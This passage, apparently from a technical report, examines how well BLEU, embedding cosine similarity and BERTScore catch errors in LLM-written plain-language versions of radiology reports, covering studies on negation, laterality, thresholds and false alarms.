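| Changes "likely represent atelectasis or aspiration" | "likely due to collapsed lung areas or inhaled food/liquid" | 0.704 | The same, with "inhalation of food/liquid" | 0.712 |
| "No evidence of pneumonia" | "No signs of pneumonia" | 0.971 | "No evidence of pneumonia" | 0.999 |

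The refinement improved the recommendation. The initial translation recommended another X-ray "to be sure" but left out what the doctors wanted to be sure about. The refined version restores the mention of a possible nodule, and the similarity rises from 0.731 to 0.911. Some of that rise probably comes from the wording, since the refined sentence follows the original almost phrase by phrase.

Refinement made the sentence about the spots worse. It changed "might just be", a reasonable translation of the radiologist's "could represent", to "most likely just", which implies that the spots are probably harmless. The radiologist did not say that, and a patient who reads it may see less reason to come back for the second X-ray. Yet the similarity score rose slightly, from 0.776 to 0.778, and Zhao and colleagues present the rising scores as evidence that refinement improves the translations.

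The prompts probably caused this error. Both the translation prompt and the checking prompt include the sample translation "The unclear spots seen in both lungs are most likely just shadows from nipples." GPT-4o's refined sentence is identical except that it has "lung bases" instead of "lungs". The sample would suit another report in the dataset, where the radiologist wrote that the spots "most likely represent nipple shadows". GPT-4o seems to have copied it into a report where the radiologist was less sure. The check was unlikely to catch the mistake because its prompt contained the same sentence.

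No threshold would have sorted these sentences correctly. The sentence about the lower lungs is an acceptable translation in both versions, but it scores lowest each time. A threshold of 0.75 would reject it and accept the false reassurance about the spots. A threshold of 0.71 would accept the refined sentence, but also the initial recommendation that left out the nodule. At 0.8, the program would reject both the acceptable sentence and the misleading one.

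The pneumonia sentence shows how the loop can undo simplification. "No signs of pneumonia" was already faithful and slightly plainer than the original, but GPT-4o changed it back to the radiologist's exact words, and the score rose to 0.999. It also changed "the lower parts of both lungs" to "both lung bases". Copying the original is the easiest way to raise cosine similarity, as it is with BLEU, so a program that retries until the score is high enough will tend to select translations that stay close to the technical text.

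Another feedback loop gives a similar reason for caution about rising scores. Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI*, had GPT-4 simplify 50 medical texts on rheumatology. A program listed the medical terms that had disappeared, and GPT-4 rewrote the text to include them. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.847 before the terms went back in. Afterwards it depended on which terms the program supplied:

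| Terms supplied to GPT-4 | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| None (first simplification) | 0.847 |
| Three missing terms, chosen at random | 0.863 |
| The three missing terms GPT-4 ranked most important | 0.876 |
| A larger random selection of missing terms | 0.897 |
| All missing terms | 0.916 |

The larger random selection raised the score more than the three terms that GPT-4 ranked as most important, so the cosine similarity reflected the amount of restored content more than its importance. Nandiraju and colleagues included the random selections as controls, to check that the score would not rise whatever information was added. But every random term came from the original text, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding false information. The team also assumed that higher similarity meant more complete information, and did not have clinicians check the results.

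### How well a threshold of 0.8 separates pairs

Zhao and colleagues also applied GritLM to the two sets of sentence pairs on which BLEU had ranked disagreement above agreement. They calculated the share of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

| Share of pairs above 0.8 | Same meaning, different wording | Different meaning, similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Professional sentences | 50% | 2% |
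| Lay translations | 51% | 1% |

These results are far better than BLEU's. Few of the disagreeing pairs passed, even though their wording was similar. But the threshold would also have rejected about half of the pairs that agreed. If faithful lay sentences failed at the same rate, independently of each other, only about 3% of faithful five-sentence reports would pass in full on the first attempt (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

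That calculation is only a rough guide to hospital use. The team chose the agreeing pairs for their different wording, which makes them harder than average. On the other hand, the two sentences in each pair were written in the same style, either professional or lay. A hospital would compare a lay sentence with a professional one, and the change of style may lower the cosine further, as it seems to have done for the sentence about the lower lungs.

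The 2% figure also needs careful interpretation because some of the disagreeing pairs differ in several ways at once. For example, one pair contrasts a normal heart with low lung volumes and a mildly enlarged heart. An LLM's mistake may change only one word in a sentence, which is much harder for embeddings to detect.

On complete reports, GritLM had only a small advantage over word overlap. Zhao and colleagues asked three people to compare computer-generated reports with reference reports and estimate the proportion of sentences that matched in meaning. With both texts in lay language, GritLM's embedding score correlated with their ratings at 0.601, compared with 0.586 for each of the word-overlap metrics, ROUGE-1 and METEOR. The comparison should have favored the embedding score, which measures nearly the same thing the people were asked to estimate.

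### What the human check accepted

After the loop finished, Zhao and colleagues had people check a random sample of 500 sentence pairs, and the checkers judged over 98% to be correct matches. If the sample is representative, fewer than about 1,000 of the 50,000 pairs are wrong.

However, the more sentences a report has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Reports in the team's other dataset average about five sentences. If errors occur independently at a rate of 2% per sentence, about 10% of five-sentence reports would contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096).

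The figure also depends on who did the checking, which the description of the check doesn't specify. For the separate rating task, the team recruited linguistics students and medical PhD students. Readers like these can spot a missing sentence or a reversed negation, but a radiologist might object to pairs that look fine to them. Several of the published examples are open to such objections:

| Original | Lay version | Possible objection |
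|---|---|---|
| "no focal consolidation" | "no evidence of a specific infection" | Consolidation is a visible sign, and infection is one of its causes |
| No "pleural effusion" | No "fluid in the lungs" | A pleural effusion is around the lungs |
| Clips "potentially within the breast" | Clips "likely in the breast" | More certain than the original |
| "Both lung fields are clear" | "Both lungs look healthy with no problems" | A clear X-ray doesn't rule out every lung problem |

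The translation of "consolidation" is the most debatable. Pneumonia is a common cause of consolidation, but bleeding and some cancers can look the same, and a patient can have a lung infection that the X-ray doesn't show. "No infection" therefore rules out a diagnosis when the radiologist reported only seeing no focal consolidation. In defense of the translation, doctors often order a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia, so the patient wants to know about infection. "No signs of infection on this X-ray" would address that without ruling infection out.

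Mistakes like this can spread through a dataset. The other sample translation in both prompts begins "No signs of infection, fluid, or air outside of the lung", and similar phrases recur in the published examples. Some drop "signs of", which turns a cautious statement into a firm one. Replacing "consolidation" with "infection" is unlikely to produce a low similarity score, because the two words occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings.

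In another of the same pairs, the lay translation repeats an apparent mistake in the original. The original describes a collapsed vertebra (a bone of the spine) "without information about the age of the patient", but the radiologist probably meant the age of the fracture, which an X-ray often can't show. A checker that compares the two sentences would correctly accept the translation because it is faithful to the original.

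### Matching in two directions

The acceptance loop compares each original sentence with its own translation, so a missing translation is easy to notice. Checking a finished lay version is harder because the program first has to work out which sentences correspond. A simple method compares every lay sentence with every original sentence and counts a match when their cosine similarity reaches the threshold. The result depends on whether the program counts matched lay sentences or matched original sentences.

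Support is the share of lay sentences that match something in the original. Coverage is the share of original sentences that match something in the lay version:

support = matched lay sentences ÷ all lay sentences

coverage = matched original sentences ÷ all original sentences

Suppose the original report has five sentences and the LLM translates four of them faithfully but drops the recommendation for another scan. All four lay sentences match, so support is 4/4, but coverage is 4/5 because the recommendation has no match. The table shows other cases, assuming the threshold makes no errors on individual sentences.

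| Lay version of a five-sentence original | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All five sentences translated faithfully | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| One sentence dropped | 4/4 | 4/5 |
| One invented sentence added | 5/6 | 5/5 |
| One sentence altered so that it no longer matches | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| One faithful sentence repeated five times | 5/5 | 1/5 |

In the main text of *X-ray Made Simple*, Zhao and colleagues describe their evaluation method as calculating the proportion of matched sentences in both the candidate report and the reference report. But the pseudocode in the appendix counts only the candidate's matching sentences and divides by the candidate's length, so it measures only support. If a hospital used this code with the lay version as the candidate, a lay version consisting only of "No evidence of pneumonia" could score 100% against the nipple-shadow report. Repeating the sentence wouldn't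 lower the score, because the code has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping.

Another step in the method could hide errors. Before counting matches, the program replaces each sentence in both reports with the lay translation of the most similar sentence in the dataset. But near-duplicates, meaning sentences with a cosine similarity above 0.8, had already been removed from the dataset. If a sentence about the left lung and one about the right lung were that similar, only one of them would have stayed in. The program could then replace both with the same translation, and a report that named the wrong side would match perfectly.

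Prabhu and colleagues use both directions in a score for professional reports. They calculate how well the reference supports each sentence of the candidate and how well the candidate covers the abnormal sentences of the reference, then take the lower value so that good support can't make up for poor coverage. Ignoring normal sentences reduces the penalty for shortened reports, which often leave out routine negatives. But a negative finding can be the most important one for the patient, as "no aggressive osseous lesions" is for a woman with a history of breast cancer. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that dropping such a finding can matter clinically. For lay versions, requiring coverage of every original sentence and letting a person decide which omissions are harmless would be safer.

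### Averages that hide one bad sentence

Averaging the sentence scores gives a department a single number for each report, but it can hide a bad sentence. If four sentences have a cosine of 0.95 and one has 0.30, the average is 0.82, and the report passes a threshold of 0.8 even though one sentence is almost certainly wrong.

In the nipple-shadow report, the four initial translations have an average similarity of 0.796 and the refined ones 0.850. A threshold of 0.8 on the average would narrowly reject the initial version, which kept the radiologist's doubt, and accept the refined version, which removed it. Using the lowest sentence score instead would prevent good sentences from compensating for a bad one, but here it would direct a reviewer to the sentence about the lower lungs, which is acceptable.

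Some researchers compare embeddings of whole documents instead of sentences, which causes a similar problem. Prabhu and colleagues inserted a single wrong sentence into reports and had an LLM reword the same reports without changing their meaning. A useful score should be lower for the report with the error than for the reworded one. On chest X-ray reports from hospitals outside the training data, whole-report similarity was lower for the error in only 53.7% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Matching sentences in both directions raised this to 61.8%. For CT reports, the figures were 54.1% and 71.7%. Rewording every sentence can evidently move a report's embedding about as far as one serious error does, even with a model built for radiology. This is probably a problem for lay versions, in which nearly every sentence changes.

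Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, show what a whole-document threshold can miss. They used 64 German reports from a clinic for older people at risk of falling. Like radiology reports, these combine findings with recommendations. The LLM Gemma simplified all 64, and two physicians simplified 32 each. The team treated a cosine similarity of 0.7 or higher, a threshold taken from research on paraphrase detection, as a sign that a simplified text had kept the original's meaning.

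The average similarity score passed the threshold for both the physicians' versions (0.767) and Gemma's (0.749). Two experts then rated the texts without knowing who had written them, and both found Gemma's versions less complete. In 48 cases, at least one expert gave Gemma the lower rating for completeness. The team reviewed these cases and found three omissions with a direct effect on treatment: one recommendation for an MRI scan and two referrals to hospital. Gemma's versions were about 40% shorter on average. Reimann and colleagues conclude that high similarity doesn't guarantee a complete or safe text.

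Three omissions in 64 reports is a small number, and the team reports that a newer version of Gemma did not repeat them. Still, the difference of 0.018 between the two averages was weak evidence of the omissions, because things like length, style and vocabulary can easily change the cosine by that much.

### Split and merged sentences

Sentence-by-sentence matching works best when each original sentence has exactly one lay counterpart, but good plain-language writers often split long sentences and combine short ones.

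Zhao and colleagues publish examples of both. One original sentence covers two findings: the outline of the heart and central chest is normal, and there is no acute heart or lung problem. The lay version splits these into two sentences. Each contains only half of the original sentence's content, so each may fall below the threshold even though together they are complete. The program would then report two unsupported lay sentences and one uncovered original sentence, where a human reader would find nothing missing.

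Another lay version merges two original sentences into one, which says that the heart has a normal shape and that the lungs are clear, with no fluid or air around them. The LLM also left out the original's finding that the lung's blood vessels and the outlines of the central chest are normal. A low cosine alone wouldn't show whether the merger, the omission or both caused it.

One way to prevent the mismatch is to require one lay sentence for each original sentence, as Zhao and colleagues did in a prompt for whole reports. A program can then compare sentences by position and flag any translation with a different number of sentences. This rule leaves less freedom to write clearly, because a long sentence with three findings can't be split into shorter ones.

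Another solution is to split both texts into smaller units before comparing them. *RadSEM* (2026), a method for comparing professional reports, uses an LLM to rewrite each report as a list of single-finding sentences, then allows one sentence to match several in the other report. The heart outline and the absence of an acute problem would become separate items in both texts, and the missing blood vessels would appear as an unmatched item instead of a slightly lower cosine. But the LLM that splits the texts can also make mistakes. If it drops a "possibly" while rewriting the original, the comparison won't show that the lay version dropped it too.

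## Whether embedding similarity notices a changed negation, side or size

Zhao and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 rejected nearly every sentence pair that disagreed, but an LLM's mistake may change only one word. In a perturbation test, researchers deliberately introduce an error that small and check whether the score falls.

### How a perturbation test works

Scoring the altered copies of the invented nodule report with BLEU and ROUGE was a small test of this kind. The tester starts with a faithful lay version and puts one error in each copy, such as a reversed negation, the wrong side, a missing "probably" or a missing sentence. If the report gives a size, the tester might also change "a 6-millimeter spot in your left lung" to "a 6-centimeter spot" in another copy.

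The tester then scores every copy against the original report. Harmless rewording lowers most scores too, so a lower score for a faulty copy proves little by itself. A good test also includes harmless changes, such as "The spot in your left lung is 6 millimeters wide", and compares the two drops in score. *ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of scores for radiology reports, pairs the two kinds of change. It counts changing left-sided rib fractures to right-sided ones as a significant error, but not changing "left retrocardiac opacity" to "opacity behind the heart on the left side".

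Researchers had already used this method on other machine-written text. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) contains 34 types of change for six text-generation tasks, each aimed at one quality of the text. For example, removing words such as "the" and "of" should lower a fluency score.

Guo and colleagues' APPLS (2024) applies the method to scores for plain-language summaries of biomedical research, covering informativeness, simplification, coherence and faithfulness. The team built summaries from source sentences, then changed them in ways that a good score should detect. They deleted or added sentences to test informativeness, and swapped numbers and named items or negated sentences to test faithfulness. None of the 14 metrics they tried, which ranged from word-overlap scores to ratings by LLMs, captured all four qualities, so they recommend using several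 together. Hospitals have the same reason to test each type of error separately, because a score that drops when a sentence is deleted may barely change when only the word "no" is deleted.

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) perturbed professional reports of spine MRI scans and measured the effect on BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings in context.

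| Change to the report | Intended effect on meaning | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial changes to structure | None | 11.5% |
| Synonyms | None | 6.6% |
| Negation added or removed | Reversed finding | 6.6% |
| Diagnostic term exchanged | Different finding | 5.5% |
| Different level of the spine | Wrong location | 5.3% |

Reversing a finding lowered the similarity score no more than swapping synonyms did, and naming the wrong part of the spine lowered it less. But the team's division between harmless and harmful changes is not entirely reliable. Their example of a harmless synonym replaces "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion", although radiologists generally class a protrusion as a herniation and a bulge as something milder. Their harmful exchanges include "stenosis" and "narrowing", which mean much the same, and a lay version would be right to replace the first with the second.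 The negation and location results don't have this problem, and both errors still lowered the score far less than the superficial changes did.

In the perturbation tests of *Information Satisfaction* (2026), BERTScore and all the word-overlap scores fell steadily as summaries became longer. Lay versions are often longer than the original reports because they explain terms, so a helpful explanation could lower the score more than naming the wrong side does.

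### Contradictions that score higher than paraphrases

Cosine similarity between whole sentences has the same weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and compared it with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. Human raters had given the paraphrase a similarity of 0.96. Five of the nine embedding models that Cao tried gave these cosines:

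| Embedding model | Headline and paraphrase | Headline and negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine models scored the negated sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally. A similarity threshold of 0.8 would accept both sentences with every model. A threshold of 0.9 would still accept the negated sentence with every model, but would reject the paraphrase with six of them.

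This was one example, and the models did better across a full test set. Given a sentence, a close paraphrase and a simple negation, eight general-purpose models rated the paraphrase as closer to the original sentence 77% of the time on average. Embeddings therefore register negation, but in almost a quarter of cases the negation was still rated closer.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a working program that used cosine similarity much as a hospital might. The program was meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original, and it flagged any whose cosine fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites with a changed meaning, and it flagged none of them because their cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One rewrite, with a cosine of 0.9608, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness.

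A stricter threshold would not have fixed the program, because the 15 faithful rewrites had cosines of 0.869 to 0.993, in the same range as the faulty ones. Frias measured the overlap with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. The AUROC is 1 if every faithful rewrite scores higher than every faulty one, 0.5 if the scores are no better than guessing, and 0 if every faulty rewrite scores higher than every faithful one.

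| Change in meaning | AUROC, first set of texts | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation weakened ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Condition deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |

Here the program did worse on weakened obligations and changed quantities than on negation, which gets most of the attention in this field. Lay versions of radiology reports can contain similar errors, such as "you could have another scan" for a firm recommendation, or centimeters for millimeters. Both test sets were small, though, with 26 faulty and 5 faithful rewrites in the first and 30 faulty and 10 faithful in the second. None of the rewrites came from radiology reports, and the program used only one embedding model.

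According to Frias, reversing an instruction usually takes changing only a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully can replace nearly all the words. In the natural examples, reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine model configurations distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Much of the models' apparent failure to detect changes in meaning therefore comes from their sensitivity to wording.

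Some lay versions stay much closer to the technical text than others, so a half-simplified report that names the wrong lung can easily score higher than a fully simplified one that names the right lung. A fixed threshold will then accept the wrong one. If both versions are thoroughly reworded, the faulty one has no built-in advantage.

Prabhu and colleagues found this pattern in radiology reports, even with an embedding model they had trained to detect such errors. In their test with one planted error per report, the model did very well when the harmless rewrite only swapped in synonyms. The faulty report scored lower than the harmless rewrite in 99.1% of comparisons for an added negation, 99.8% for an omission and 99.7% for an addition.

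The results for a wrong side were very different when an LLM had paraphrased the harmless version more broadly:

| Method | X-ray reports | CT reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of whole reports | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| Sentence matching in both directions | 45.2% | 63.0% |
| GREEN, a language model that lists errors | 80.6% | 77.8% |

When whole reports were compared by cosine similarity, the report that named the wrong side scored higher than the correct paraphrase more than nine times out of ten, compared with the half expected by chance.

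### Why opposites have similar embeddings

Developers train embedding models largely on texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it. These texts usually share a topic, but so do sentences with opposite meanings. "There is a pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" concern the same condition, appear in the same kinds of reports and have similar sentences around them. Giving them similar embeddings is often useful for search, because a doctor looking for reports about pneumothorax may want to see both.

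The standard tests encourage embedding models to treat a sentence and its negation as similar. In the dataset that Cao used, people rated sentence pairs on a scale, rescaled to run from 0 for different topics to 1 for complete equivalence. A pair gets 0.6 if it is roughly equivalent but some important information differs. Cao points out that this scale mainly reflects topic and doesn't address negation. The embedding models placed a sentence and its negation about as close together as pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8. This is defensible on that scale, but it doesn't help a patient who needs to know whether the lung has collapsed.

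The same problem is even clearer with sides and sizes, since radiologists use "left" and "right" in nearly identical sentences. Prabhu and colleagues tested the general-purpose model underlying their own on identifying which of two descriptions was closer to a third. It was right 66.1% of the time when the descriptions differed in side and 52.1% when they differed in size, where guessing would give 50%. Combining a whole sentence or report into one embedding makes such changes even harder to detect, because changing one word in a hundred may barely alter the result.

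### How much specialized training helps

If the training causes the problem, different training ought to reduce it. Prabhu and colleagues gave their model explicit rules about how much each difference should matter. For two sizes a and b in the same unit, the rule is:

size agreement = 1 − 2 × |a − b| ÷ max(a, b)

Nodule sizes of 8 mm and 9 mm have an agreement of 1 − 2 × 1/9, or 0.78, where the fraction is the difference divided by the larger size. If someone mistakes 8 mm for 8 cm, which is 80 mm, the agreement is 1 − 2 × 72/80, or −0.8. The model learns to rank the first pair well above the second, although both pairs differ by only one character.

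After this training, the model ordered artificial descriptions correctly 99.6% of the time on average across ten attributes, including size, side and certainty. It also became better at distinguishing sentence pairs that contradict each other from pairs where one sentence follows from the other. Its AUROC on this task rose from 0.897 to 0.958 on a radiology test and from 0.665 to 0.888 on a more general medical test.

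These improvements came with declines elsewhere. At one stage of training, the model distinguished sides correctly when only the side varied, but when size varied too, it placed descriptions of opposite sides closer together on average than descriptions of the same side. Further training fixed this, but accuracy on an older size test fell from 99.8% to 70.7%. On a set of radiology sentences, the correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings also fell, from 0.428 for the original model to 0.246.

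Someone also has to decide which differences matter most. Prabhu and colleagues' rules give presence and size a weight of 2.5, side 1.0 and certainty 0.6. These weights may suit a search for similar cases, but for a patient, losing the "probably" in "probably harmless" can matter more than a one-millimeter change in size. On a test with separately written sentences, certainty was one of the two attributes the finished model matched least well.

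Cao tried a remedy that takes less computation and leaves the embedding model unchanged. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each position in the embedding, and some positions separate paraphrases from negations better than others. Cao estimated each position's contribution from examples and gave the useful ones more weight. On the simple test, average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. A harder test mixed negations with antonyms and offered three choices, so guessing would give 33%. Weights learned from 1,000 training examples raised average accuracy on this test from 59.2% to 75.2%.

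Even at the better figure, one answer in four is wrong. The gain may also not carry over to a new setting. Frias tried to repair the audited program by replacing its embedding model with the one that had done best in the matched comparison, but the program did no better than guessing. It still had to compare texts with different amounts of rewording.

### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

The similarity score can be partly an accident of how developers trained the model. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a simple class of models that recommend products. Such a model predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the user's and the item's embeddings position by position and adding the results.

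Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 1), film A has (3, 1) and film B has (3, −1). The dot products give predictions of 4 for film A and 2 for film B, and the cosine between the films is 8/10, or 0.8. Doubling the second number for both films and halving it for the user gives (1, 0.5) for the user, (3, 2) for film A and (3, −2) for film B. The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films drops to 5/13, or 0.38. Doubling the films' first number instead, and halving the user's, would raise it to 0.95. One common training method doesn't favor any of these versions, so the films' similarity is arbitrary. Steck and colleagues show that, in an extreme case, every item can have a cosine of zero with every other item.

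The proof covers linear models, and the cosines are unique under a second common training method. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep models, including those that embed sentences, but did not test any. One remedy they propose is to train the model directly on cosine similarity. Many sentence-embedding models, including Prabhu and colleagues', are already trained this way, so their cosines are not arbitrary in the strict sense.

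Cosine scores from different embedding models have no common scale, because the models are trained only to rank pairs. In Cao's results, sentence pairs that people had rated as almost completely dissimilar mostly had cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but with the E5 models they had cosines between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore reject most unrelated sentences with one model but could accept many of them with another.

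For this reason, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, ignored the cosine values and used only the rankings they produced. They had six LLMs translate 20 French discharge letters into English and compared the translations with the originals using three embedding models. All three ranked Phi4 first, but the clinicians who read the translations rated it only around neutral and found invented content in two of its 20 letters. They were satisfied with Mistral-small, which the embeddings ranked third overall, and found no invented content in its translations. The embeddings did identify the worst system, whose translations broke off early. This fits the other evidence, since a large omission changes an embedding far more than a wrong word does.

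### Setting a threshold from labeled pairs

A hospital that wants to use cosine similarity has to find its own threshold. It needs original sentences paired with lay versions, and clinicians to label each lay version as faithful or faulty. After the program scores every pair, staff can count how many faulty versions would pass (false acceptances) and how many faithful versions would fail (false rejections) at each possible threshold.

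In a hypothetical set of ten pairs, the five faithful versions score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79, and the five faulty ones score 0.93, 0.86, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.62.

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% | 40% |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty versions that the check catches, and specificity is the share of faithful versions that it lets through. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-rejection rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. Here a faithful version outscores a faulty one in 19 of the 25 possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.76.

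The best point on the curve depends on the purpose. A common rule is to use the threshold with the highest value of sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. In the example, J is 0.4 at both 0.75 and 0.80, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. It also treats false rejections and false acceptances as equally bad. A hospital would usually rather have a clinician read a faithful text unnecessarily than send out a faulty one, so it would accept a higher threshold.

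*Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* describes a similar choice of threshold in a search of maternity notes. At a threshold of 0.75, 64 of 93 retrieved sentences contained the language the researchers were looking for. They suggest a lower threshold when missing a case would be worse than reading extra ones, and a higher threshold when precision matters more. This advice is reversed for checking lay versions, because a higher threshold sends more texts to a human reader.

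The labeled pairs must resemble the texts that the program will check. In Frias's experiments, the best threshold differed by a median of 0.26 between texts that shared many words with the original and texts that shared few. Frias also built a check that used both cosine similarity and word overlap. Its accuracy, averaged over faithful and faulty texts, was 75% on one set of texts and 53% on another from a separate session. A hospital should therefore choose the threshold on one set of reports and test it on another, preferably from a different department or LLM.

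### What a good check would do with 1,000 reports

Even a check with fairly good sensitivity and specificity produces many false alarms when errors are uncommon. Suppose a department creates 1,000 lay versions, 72 of them contain an error, in line with the pooled rate in Alabed and colleagues' review, and the check has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The sensitivity and specificity are hypothetical, and the evidence above suggests cosine similarity would do worse.

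| | Contains an error | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 58 | 93 | 151 |
| Passed | 14 | 835 | 849 |
| Total | 72 | 928 | 1,000 |

The check catches 80% of the 72 faulty versions, or about 58, and misses 14. It also flags 10% of the 928 faithful ones, or about 93, so only 38% of the 151 flagged versions contain an error. The error rate among the 849 that pass is about 1.7%, compared with 7.2% among all 1,000. This reduction justifies having a clinician read 151 texts instead of all 1,000, provided that the department can tolerate sending out 14 faulty ones.

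If a stricter threshold raised sensitivity to 95% but lowered specificity to 60%, the check would miss only about 4 faulty versions, but the clinician would have to read about 440 versions in all.

When an error is rarer, a larger share of the flagged reports are false alarms. Prabhu and colleagues report results for a program that labeled 189,312 chest X-ray reports, of which only 187 mentioned a compression fracture. The program had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 96.4% for this label, so it would have flagged about 178 of the 187, along with roughly 6,800 reports that did not mention a compression fracture. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same reports.

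A check with an overall sensitivity of 80% can still miss most errors of some types. If 50 of the 72 faulty versions had large omissions and the check caught all of them, then only 8 of its 58 catches came from the other 22 versions, and the 14 it missed could all be wrong sides, wrong sizes and lost qualifiers. A department can test for this before relying on the check by planting each type of error in faithful lay versions and measuring the sensitivity for each type separately.

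## Seventeen reading levels judged by radiologists and by BERTScore

BERTScore compares two texts word by word instead of combining each sentence or report into one embedding. In *The ethics of simplification*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used a medical version of BERTScore alongside radiologists' ratings to find out how far GPT-4 Turbo could simplify reports before they became inaccurate.

### How BERTScore matches words

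Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases when scoring machine translations and image captions. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the latter has the right meaning.

BERTScore compares two texts using a contextual embedding of each token. It calculates the cosine similarity between every token in one text and every token in the other, then matches each token to the most similar one in the other text. Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching. Several tokens can share the same match.

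Suppose the original report, in the place of the reference, has "no pleural effusion" and the lay version has "no fluid around lungs". With invented similarities, the comparison might look like this:

| | no | fluid | around | lungs | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| pleural | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| effusion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
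| Best match | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.80 | |

Recall is the average best match for the words of the original, and precision is the average best match for the words of the lay version. F1 combines the two:

recall = (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.83) ÷ 3 = 0.86

precision = (0.95 + 0.83 + 0.66 + 0.80) ÷ 4 = 0.81

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.83

Omissions mainly lower recall and additions mainly lower precision, but F1 alone doesn't show which has happened. The word "around" has no good match in the original, so it lowers precision even though the lay version needs it.

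If the lay version had "some fluid" instead, and "some" had a similarity of 0.80 to "no", F1 would drop by 0.04 to 0.79. The same reversal of meaning would lower F1 far less in a full report, because the score averages over many more words than the three in this finding.

Zhang and colleagues also offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. A word's weight is the negative log of the share of reference texts that contain it. This could backfire in radiology because "no" is common. If "no" appeared in 80% of the original reports and "effusion" in 10%, their weights would be 0.22 and 2.30, so a lost negation would count for about a tenth as much as a lost effusion.

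### Why the scores bunch near the top

Even unrelated texts get high BERTScores, as they do with the cosines of whole sentences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this comes from how language models arrange their embeddings. Greedy matching also raises the scores because it gives every word the best match available. According to the software's release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks software packages, the range of scores is extremely small with the RoBERTa model. The score still ranks texts correctly, according to the notes, but good and bad examples get very similar numbers.

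Rescaling spreads the numbers out. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average score, b, of a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences and used it as the new zero:

rescaled score = (score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

In an example in PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the same texts get an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it. That implies that b, the average score for random sentence pairs, would be about 0.83 with that model. A score of 0.88 looks good before rescaling but would become only 0.29 after it. Rescaling makes the score easier to read but no better at catching errors, because it doesn't change how the texts rank.

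### What a model trained on PubMed changes

The original BERT's vocabulary comes from Wikipedia and books, so it may split an unfamiliar medical term into fragments and match each one separately. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020) introduced PubMedBERT, which was trained from scratch on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and has its own medical vocabulary. The model did significantly worse on a set of biomedical language tasks when it used the general vocabulary instead.

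PubMed-BERTScore is BERTScore with embeddings from this model. According to Lee and colleagues, it handles medical terms better, including those for diseases, drugs and genes. But researchers write PubMed abstracts for other researchers, so the model's training text probably contains few phrases like "squished bone". Its training is likely to help more with the original report than with the lay version.

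### Seventeen versions of each report

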